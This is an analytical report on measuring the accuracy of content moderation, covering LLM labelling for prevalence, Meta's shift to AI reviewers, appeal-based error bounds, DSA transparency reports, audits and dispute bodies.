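Prevalence is also easy to mismeasure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Pinterest has used to measure it daily for more than a year. The system is more likely to sample content that many people saw or that a model rates as risky, and it then weights the results to correct for this. An LLM labels the sample for less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Before Pinterest starts measuring violations of a rule this way, it tests the LLM against labels from policy experts and against majority votes of three human labellers.

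Let θ be the true prevalence, r the share of violations that the LLM recognises, and f the share of acceptable content that it wrongly labels as a violation. The measured prevalence is then

rθ + f(1 − θ).

Suppose 1,000 of a million views are of violations, r is 0.9 and f is 0.001. The LLM correctly counts 900 of the violating views but also wrongly counts 999 acceptable ones, so the measured prevalence is nearly twice the true one. A platform that knows r and f can recover the true prevalence by subtracting f from the measured figure and dividing the result by r − f. Dobi and colleagues recommend this correction when f is large relative to the measured prevalence. They also treat any sudden rise in measured prevalence as suspect until experts have checked the items that contributed most to it.

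In March 2026, Meta said it would start using AI tools to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, Meta said it had cut the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from between 0.10 and 0.11 percent to between 0.07 and 0.08 percent by using LLMs to find content it had been missing. That may be right, but if similar models both remove posts and label the measurement sample, any violation they miss stays up and goes uncounted. Meta could rule this out by having people label part of the same sample.

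### Language models against human reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. By June, AI had taken over about half of the review tasks, according to Social Media Today (2026), which cites the Financial Times. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises the same report, says Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals and told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Test results for one model would not necessarily hold for the other.

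Meta says that every model must meet accuracy benchmarks before it makes real decisions, and that staff monitor it afterwards. The company doesn't state what the benchmarks are. In one early test, the new systems caught more than twice as many posts offering or seeking sex as human reviewers did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Other early results concerned scams and the impersonation of celebrities. A model that does well on these tasks may still be unable to tell a reclaimed slur from an attack.

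Meta's broadest claim is that its LLMs make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations, based on tests since March, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Both percentages are relative to human performance, which Meta doesn't state. If human reviewers removed 1,000 posts and were wrong about 90 of them, in line with Facebook's overall precision, LLMs with 13 percent fewer wrongful removals and 10 percent more correct ones would remove about 78 posts wrongly and 1,001 correctly. Precision would rise from 91 to about 93 percent, a modest gain. The calculation would be different if Meta also counts missed violations as mistakes.

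Meta employees gave a much more negative account in a Guardian article of 25 November 2026. According to Dupré, one called the change "really a mess" and described trying to contact teams about a problem and finding that they no longer existed. Others said some "skeleton teams" had half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that it is now harder for users to get a wrong decision corrected. In the earlier Financial Times report, as heise online summarises it, insiders said the rollout was too fast, the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejected this criticism. In its reply to the Guardian, it cited the 13 and 10 percent figures, pointed out that users can appeal, and called claims of politically biased enforcement baseless.

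The employees are anonymous, may have their own reasons to dislike the change, and give no error rates. Meta also has a reason to favor the change, which could save it billions of dollars, though it denies that cost is the motive. Both accounts could also be true. Suppose human reviewers make 900 mistakes in widely spoken languages and 100 in a smaller one, while the LLMs make 750 and 120. Total mistakes would fall by 13 percent, but mistakes in the smaller language would rise by 20 percent.

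Meta could largely settle the matter by publishing its test results for each rule and language. The Oversight Board's co-chairs asked for something similar in March. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the potential benefits but urged Meta to share its results and show how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones".

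### What successful appeals prove

Platforms also learn about their mistakes from users who appeal. Platforms in the EU overturned about 30 percent of the decisions that users contested over two years, according to European Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. People usually distrust appeals as evidence of the overall error rate because users who appeal aren't typical. For example, users who know they broke a rule may not bother to appeal.

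Agarwal and colleagues argue that appeals are still good evidence of a minimum. If a platform reverses 47,000 removals because they were wrong, it made at least 47,000 wrongful removals, whoever appealed and why. Wrongly treated users who stay silent can only add to that number. The argument applies to one slice of moderation at a time and uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | Automated removals in the slice |
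| R | Those that the platform reversed after an appeal |
| F | Removals that were wrong under the platform's own rules, which nobody can count directly |
| b | The error budget that the platform declared in advance |
| ε | The share of counted reversals that don't show a genuine mistake |

At least (1 − ε)R removals were wrong, so F/D, the share of wrongful removals, is at least (1 − ε)R/D. The platform has therefore missed its target if

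(1 − ε)R/D > b.

In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of the removals and has an error budget of 3 percent. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong. If a tenth of the reversals were granted for some other reason, the minimum is still 4.23 percent. The conclusion that the platform exceeded its budget fails only if ε, the share of reversals that did not correct a mistake, is at least 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2 percent. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even value so that readers can judge whether it is plausible.

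The platform can tell that it has exceeded its budget without waiting for all the appeals. In the example, this happens at the 30,001st reversal, after about 64 percent of the eventual total. If the eventual total were 150,000, it would happen after 20 percent. Checking every day does no harm, because the number of reversals can only grow.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Every counted reversal concerns one of the D removals, and no removal counts twice. To test its removals from March, a platform has to follow those removals until their appeals end, rather than count whatever reversals it makes in March.
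- The second reviewer applies the same policy to the same evidence, just as strictly. A reversal that follows a rule change, or one made out of goodwill, doesn't show that the original decision was wrong. The parameter ε allows for some of these.
- The platform set b before it knew the results, and meant it as a target for this particular set of removals rather than as a long-term aim.

The second assumption excludes some of the hardest cases in toxicity moderation. If a user wins an appeal over a reclaimed slur by explaining that he is gay, the reviewer has considered new evidence, so the reversal doesn't count.

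Meta couldn't simply use its published figures for this check. Meta says the posts it restores include some restored without an appeal and some where "circumstances change". The 91 percent precision is also a result, not a target. EU law requires platforms to report such results but not to commit to a target beforehand, so there may be none to compare with the reversals. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to publish a target for each slice where the numbers are large enough. They expect some platforms to choose easy targets, and suggest requiring them to publish the ones they use internally.

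A platform without a declared budget might instead compare reversals with its sampled audit. If the audit implies at most 30,000 wrongful removals but the platform has reversed 47,000, the two figures conflict. Agarwal and colleagues built an alarm based on this comparison first, then realised that it doesn't detect bad moderation. If precision falls to 85 percent on a million removals and the audit measures this correctly, the audit's upper limit will be at least 150,000 wrongful removals. Genuine reversals can't exceed the true number of wrongful removals, so they won't trigger the alarm however bad moderation becomes. The alarm is triggered only when the audit's range misses the true value or an assumption about the records is false, so it can show that the published precision may be unreliable. But if second reviewers misread the same idiom as the classifier and the auditors, they will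 reject the appeals too, and comparing reversals with either the budget or the audit won't reveal the problem.

### A ceiling on recall

User reports set a corresponding limit on recall. Let C be the number of posts that the platform first left up and then removed after confirming a user's report, δ the share of these that weren't genuine misses, and T the number of correct removals among the original D. The platform missed at least (1 − δ)C violations, so

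recall ≤ T / (T + (1 − δ)C).

Suppose the platform with a million removals also confirms 140,000 missed posts, and all of them are genuine misses. Even if every removal was correct, its recall can't exceed 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7 percent. If the 47,000 reversals were genuine too, at most 953,000 removals were correct, and the limit falls to 87.2 percent. Either way, the platform can't have met a recall target of 95 percent. Even using the 87.7 percent limit, that would remain true unless more than about 62 percent of the confirmed reports weren't genuine misses.

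D has to include every way the platform removes violations in that slice, a condition Agarwal and colleagues consider especially fragile. If a separate system also removes hateful posts and the platform leaves those removals out of D, the calculated limit on recall will be too low. The ratio of C to D can also rise because D shrinks, for example after the platform narrows its rule, even if moderation is no worse.

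When users file few reports, the upper limit is still correct but looser. This looseness is a serious weakness for hate speech in a closed group whose members all enjoy it. Dobi and colleagues note that some users don't report content they have searched for, so a platform that relied on reports could miss most of the group's posts and still have a high upper limit.

### When nothing shows up

A platform can pass the appeals check without moderating well, because rejecting more appeals lowers the number of reversals without correcting any wrongful removal. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people whose accounts Meta has wrongly deleted can often appeal only through more AI. If a platform lets a model judge appeals about posts that a similar model removed, a low number of reversals may only mean that both models make the same mistakes.

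Sometimes the check can't detect a failure. If users can appeal only 2 percent of removals, reversals will never exceed a 3 percent budget, even if every removal was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a slice as "uninformative" rather than as passing. They say their method can show that a platform missed its target but can't certify that its moderation is good. They have not tested it on data from Meta or any other platform, so it is unknown how often reversals would exceed a realistic budget.

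Agarwal and colleagues also say that nobody should present the method as evidence of fairness or non-discrimination. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts in each of two languages, 5,000 of them wrongly in each, and has an error budget of 2 percent. In the first language, 60 percent of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and win, and the 3,000 reversals show that the platform exceeded its error budget. In the second, only 10 percent do so, perhaps because the appeal form is badly translated. The platform makes 500 reversals there and finds no problem, although its error rate was the same in both languages.

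## Checks from outside the platform

Precision audits and appeal counts come from the platform's own records and reviewers. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish some of these figures and gives outsiders ways to check them.

The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* sets out the main duties. At least once a year, services that carry or store users' content must report on their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the law calls very large online platforms, must report every six months and give accuracy figures for each official EU language.

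At least once a year, these large platforms must also assess the risks their services create. For a toxicity classifier, these include wrongful removals and missed abuse. An independent auditor checks each year whether the platform has complied with the law, and the platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it.

When a platform removes or restricts a post, it has to give the user a "statement of reasons". It also sends a record of the decision, without the post itself, to a public database that the European Commission runs. A user who disagrees can complain to the platform and also take the dispute to an independent body.

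### The first standardised reports

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a standard reporting template with fields for accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave posts up. The first reports to use this template came out in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports of eight large social networks and the 630 million records they sent to the public database for the same period.

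Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages, and X for only seven. The paper says in one place that LinkedIn gave figures for 22 languages and in another that it reported by country, so its case is unclear. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, which is a poor substitute because a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

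The table shows the overall figures the platforms reported. The last column, calculated from the other three, is an estimate of how much of the tested content broke the rules.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | Roughly 7% |
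| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | Roughly 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | No possible value |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | About 75% |
| YouTube | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

Facebook's system could have perfect reported accuracy and still miss almost half of all violations. Suppose that 1,000 of a million posts, or 0.1 percent, break the rules. A program that removed nothing would be 99.9 percent accurate. With a recall of 52 percent and a precision of 96 percent, the system catches 520 violations, misses 480, and removes about 22 acceptable posts. Those 502 mistakes in a million decisions give an accuracy of 99.95 percent, which rounds to 1.00.

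### What the platforms probably measured

The same arithmetic can run backwards. Let A be accuracy, P precision, r recall and π the share of tested posts that break the rules. Every mistake is either a missed violation or a wrongful removal. Missed violations make up π(1 − r) of the posts and wrongful removals make up πr(1 − P)/P. Together they equal 1 − A, so

π = (1 − A) / [(1 − r) + r(1 − P)/P].

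For TikTok, π is about 0.96. If TikTok calculated all three figures from the same posts, nearly all of those posts were violations, so they can't have been a random sample of what people upload. They may have been posts that TikTok's systems or users had already flagged. A recall of 94 percent on such posts would be weak evidence of recall on violations that nobody flagged. X's and Pinterest's figures have the same problem to a lesser degree.

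Facebook's figures are consistent with a sample in which violations are rare, as they are on a real platform. Its recall of 52 percent may therefore look worse than TikTok's 94 percent only because Facebook used a more realistic test. Ranking the platforms by recall could favour the one with the easiest test.

No value of π fits Snapchat's figures. Given the precision and recall Snapchat reported, its accuracy can't be much below 90 percent, but it reported 84 percent. It may have averaged the figures over several systems, or defined one of the measures unusually. Other platforms may have done the same, in which case the estimates in the last column are unreliable.

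Taken literally, YouTube's recall means its automated tools caught 15 of every 10,000 violations in users' content. That is hard to believe. YouTube also reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content in those six months. If only half of them were correct automated removals, a recall of 0.0015 would imply 10 billion violations, or about 20 for each monthly user YouTube reported in the EU. A mistake in the calculation, or a denominator that counts something else, seems more likely. Trujillo and colleagues cite no explanation from Google, but they say the contrast with the near-perfect recall for advertisements raises questions about how to interpret and compare such figures.

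### Reports that don't match the database

Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with the database, since both should describe the same decisions. For actions platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, Facebook's totals were close, at 172 million in the report and 184 million in the database. YouTube reported 30 million such actions against users' content but sent only about 170,000 records to the database. Snapchat reported 19.8 million and sent 690,000, and X reported 20.9 million and sent none.

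The records also don't match the reports on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as decisions made without automation, even though it usually acted on the day the content appeared.

These mismatches show that at least one source is incomplete or uses different definitions, but they don't show which one. Platforms may count actions differently in each source or have separate teams prepare them. If a platform leaves a removal out of both sources, comparing them can't reveal it.

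Most platforms published a second round of standardised reports in August 2026. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, says that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of the year, 94.1 percent of them automatically, without human review. If the precision of automated removals was still 97.6 percent, about 2.3 million of them were wrong. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

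### Two gaps in the law

The DSA requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated tools but doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could have people recheck a sample of its decisions, calculate accuracy from the results of complaints, or only describe its accuracy in words.

How a platform defines accuracy can affect the figure it reports more than the quality of its moderation does. In a hypothetical example, a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, and reverses 10,000 of those removals after complaints. If it defines accuracy as the share of removals it didn't reverse, its accuracy is 99 percent. If it then rejects half of the complaints it used to grant, its accuracy rises to 99.5 percent. Reliable reviewers judging a random sample of the removals would find about 95 percent of them right in both cases.

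The standard template reduces this problem by requiring platforms to explain how they calculated each figure. But the template's request for "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" creates another problem, because recall depends on violations that the platform did not remove. A platform that took this phrase literally might test only content its systems had already flagged, which could produce figures like TikTok's.

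Platforms also don't have to declare a target in advance, so Facebook can report that it misses 48 percent of violations without breaking any promise. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to declare targets, but acknowledge that a separate one for every rule, language and product would create a lot of paperwork. A platform would also have to publish which posts each target covers, because otherwise it could keep the target and quietly change that definition.

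One argument against prescribing a single method for calculating accuracy is that if lawmakers chose a bad one, every platform would be stuck with it. This is a reasonable worry about sampling methods, but a much weaker reason to let one platform measure recall on ordinary posts and another on posts it has already flagged. The law could define recall and still let platforms decide how to estimate it.

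### What the independent audits examined

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the audits of 23 large platforms and search engines. KPMG has audited some of them, including TikTok. Auditors gave 19 of the 23 a negative overall opinion, but only 6 percent of the opinions on individual obligations were negative, and 79 percent were positive without any comments.

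Overall audit opinions are also inconsistent between companies. X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any single obligation, but gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors faced the same difficulty and gave no overall opinion, so audits of the largest platforms can be the least conclusive.

The published findings on automated moderation are mostly about whether platforms disclosed what the law requires. Twenty-two percent of auditors' opinions on the basic duty to report were negative, down from 31 percent a year earlier. Auditors said some reports lacked figures for accuracy and errors, or didn't match the company's internal data. On the extra reporting duties for large platforms, three opinions were negative and seven were positive with comments. Auditors noted that some platforms hadn't published accuracy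 figures for each language.

The DSA also requires platforms to apply their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, which bears more directly on whether removals are right. KPMG says that all the audited services did so. As evidence, it cites processes and controls under other parts of the law, but it gives no error rate. A company can have sound procedures for training reviewers, monitoring a classifier and answering complaints, and still remove far too many harmless posts in one language.

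The audits in KPMG's comparison also predate the standardised figures. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), which responds to audits of the year to May 2025, lists recommendations on terms and conditions, users' reports and risk assessment, but none on Article 15 of the DSA, which requires the accuracy figures. YouTube did not publish its recall of 0.0015 until February 2026.

### Samples of 25

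*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) studies how the first round of audits chose what to examine. The accounting firm EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Google's services, among others. One of these audits, Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), covers August 2023 to May 2024. According to EY's reports, auditors sampled 25 items wherever there were more than 250 to choose from, and checked at least 15 more if they found exceptions.

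Such samples are far too small to measure a classifier's error rate. If 10 percent of a platform's removals were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no mistakes about 7 percent of the time. If 5 percent were wrong, it would contain none about 28 percent of the time. The sample would also include only about one removal per language if it were spread over the 24 official languages.

In EY's defence, these samples test whether an item has a required attribute, such as whether the platform answered a notice. A few cases can show that a procedure works if it should work the same way every time. They show less about toxicity decisions, because a classifier that handles plain insults correctly may fail on reclaimed slurs. Sekwenz and colleagues also criticise EY's reports for not explaining which attributes auditors tested or how those attributes relate to particular risks.

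Other firms disclosed less. KPMG linked the size of its random samples to the level of risk. Deloitte mentioned mathematical models without naming them and sometimes relied on auditors' judgement instead of statistical sampling. Outsiders would struggle to repeat such an audit or compare two platforms.

The researchers found similar differences in the platforms' own risk assessments. Snapchat described daily random samples with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. YouTube used samples of undisclosed size to estimate how many violations it had missed. Meta mentioned "continuous testing" but didn't elaborate.

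Sekwenz and colleagues propose that auditors draw separate samples for each kind of risk, taking language and country into account. At least two people would judge every post against a written guide, and a team of experts would settle disagreements. Auditors would look at posts from before moderation as well as those still visible afterwards, because they can learn only what the platform missed from the posts that remain.

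This would make audits much more expensive, but the audit duty applies only to companies with enormous numbers of users. The public also can't learn from an audit whether the accuracy figures are right unless the auditors check a meaningful number of removals.

### Taking a dispute to an outside body

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent bodies that settle disputes under the DSA. Its staff check whether a platform's decision followed the platform's own rules, including any exceptions based on human rights. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these results for April 2025 to March 2026, counting only cases in which staff saw the content.

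| Type of dispute | Cases reviewed | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| of which, removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Platform left up a reported post | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| of which, reported as hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

It overturned 83 percent of TikTok's decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, 74 percent of Instagram's, 61 percent of Facebook's and 58 percent of YouTube's.

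These overturn rates depend on which users complain, so they are a poor measure of how often platforms make mistakes. They don't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong. As an invented example, suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, and 1 percent of the first platform's removals and 10 percent of the second's are wrong. If 52 users whose posts were wrongly removed and 48 whose posts were correctly removed complain about each platform, a dispute body that makes no errors will overturn 52 percent of the disputed decisions for both.

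Organised campaigns also affect the results. Three civil-society groups that work on hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about posts left up. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84 percent of its cases, most of which concerned hate speech in Slovak. That is good evidence that platforms had left up many Slovak posts that broke their rules, but it can't show whether moderation was worse in Slovak than in French or Polish.

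Platforms also influence the sample by often failing to hand over the content. The Centre then usually decides for the user by default. It made 7,378 such decisions, mostly about suspended accounts, and counting them as overturned would raise the overall rate from 59 to 88 percent. A high overturn rate may therefore include default decisions. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, for instance, says that an earlier report's figure of more than three-quarters overturned was not limited to decisions the Centre had found incorrect.

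Despite these limits, the cases can identify mistakes that platforms' own appeal figures miss. Agarwal and colleagues note that outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of more than 1,800 disputes they closed in the first half of 2025. In some of these, the platform had already refused to change its decision, so its count of its own reversals leaves out the mistake.

The Centre's decisions aren't binding, and platforms only have to engage with the process in good faith. After more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases, the Centre knew of only "a handful" that platforms had carried out. In the others, platforms rejected the decision or didn't reply. An abusive post may therefore stay online even after someone wins a dispute over it.

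### The Oversight Board's view of LLM moderation

The Oversight Board has more power over individual posts, but only at Meta. Meta has committed to carrying out the Board's rulings on particular posts unless doing so would break the law. It can refuse the Board's broader recommendations, as it did when the Board wanted stricter treatment of generalisations about immigrants.

Meta also created and funded the Board, and a grant from the trust that administers the Board helped to start Appeals Centre Europe. These connections make it harder to treat the two bodies as completely separate checks. They do not prove that the decisions favour Meta, and both bodies frequently rule against it.

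The Board's cases are more useful for finding faults in a rule than for measuring a classifier. The Board selects cases because they raise important or difficult questions, so the share of decisions it overturns can't be used as an error rate.

The Oversight Board's inquiry into LLM moderation, which began in October 2026, could go further. The Board says it has had early, confidential access to the deployment of Meta's new system. It is asking for evidence on how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how well LLMs handle images, video and languages with few digital resources. It also wants advice on how platforms should explain LLM decisions to users and handle appeals.

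Confidential access lets the Board see problems that nobody could find from outside, but others may have to trust its account of them. The inquiry would be a much more useful check on Meta if the Board could publish error rates for particular rules and languages, along with the method behind them, but the Board did not promise this in its announcement.

### Testing from outside and looking inside

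Researchers don't always need a platform's cooperation. Anyone who can submit text to a moderation tool can test how it treats dialects, reclaimed slurs or different groups' names, as the audits of Twitch and five commercial services did. But a platform's internal classifier may not accept outside queries. Researchers then have to post messages and see which the platform removes, and a test account doesn't attract the same user reports or viral attention as a real one.

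Each kind of access answers different questions.

| Access to | What researchers can measure | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The tool itself | Errors on chosen texts, and the effect of changing one word | How common such texts are among real posts |
| Posts still online | How much rule-breaking content the platform left up | Posts that the platform removed |
| The DSA's public database | How many decisions platforms report, how quickly they acted and what reasons they gave | Whether a decision was right, because the records don't contain the posts |
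| Internal posts, scores and decisions | Precision and recall for each rule and language, once people have labelled a sample | Anything that the platform leaves out of the data |

The public database can still reveal patterns. *Trading nuance for scale?* found that platforms applied 99 percent of their decisions uniformly across the EU and neighbouring countries in the single market. Automated decisions tended to be faster and more uniform than manual ones. This fits the worry that automation gives less weight to local differences, but it doesn't show that the uniform decisions were wrong, because many posts break the rules wherever people read them.

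Public posts are useful for finding missed abuse, but they become less representative with time. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research on Twitter that found about 2 percent of posts became unavailable each month during the first year and a half. Users had deleted some of these posts, and the platform had removed others. A researcher who collects posts a year later will therefore underestimate how much abuse people originally saw, and can't study wrongful removals at all.

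The DSA gives researchers a right to public and internal data from the largest platforms if they study risks to society in the EU or what platforms do about them. A national regulator must first approve researchers who want internal data. They must belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge. They can apply on a website run by the Commission, and a separate legal act sets the rules for how platforms share the data.

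Using these rights has been difficult. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data, such as likes and comments. The Commission also provisionally found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions fell short of the law. The companies could still contest these findings.

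To check Facebook's recall of 52 percent, researchers would need both posts that Facebook removed and posts it left up, with enough violations among them to estimate recall reliably. If 0.1 percent of posts broke the rules, a random sample would need about 800,000 posts to contain 800 violations. Stratified sampling would reduce the number of posts to label, but researchers would still need many low-scoring posts, because those include the violations the classifier missed.
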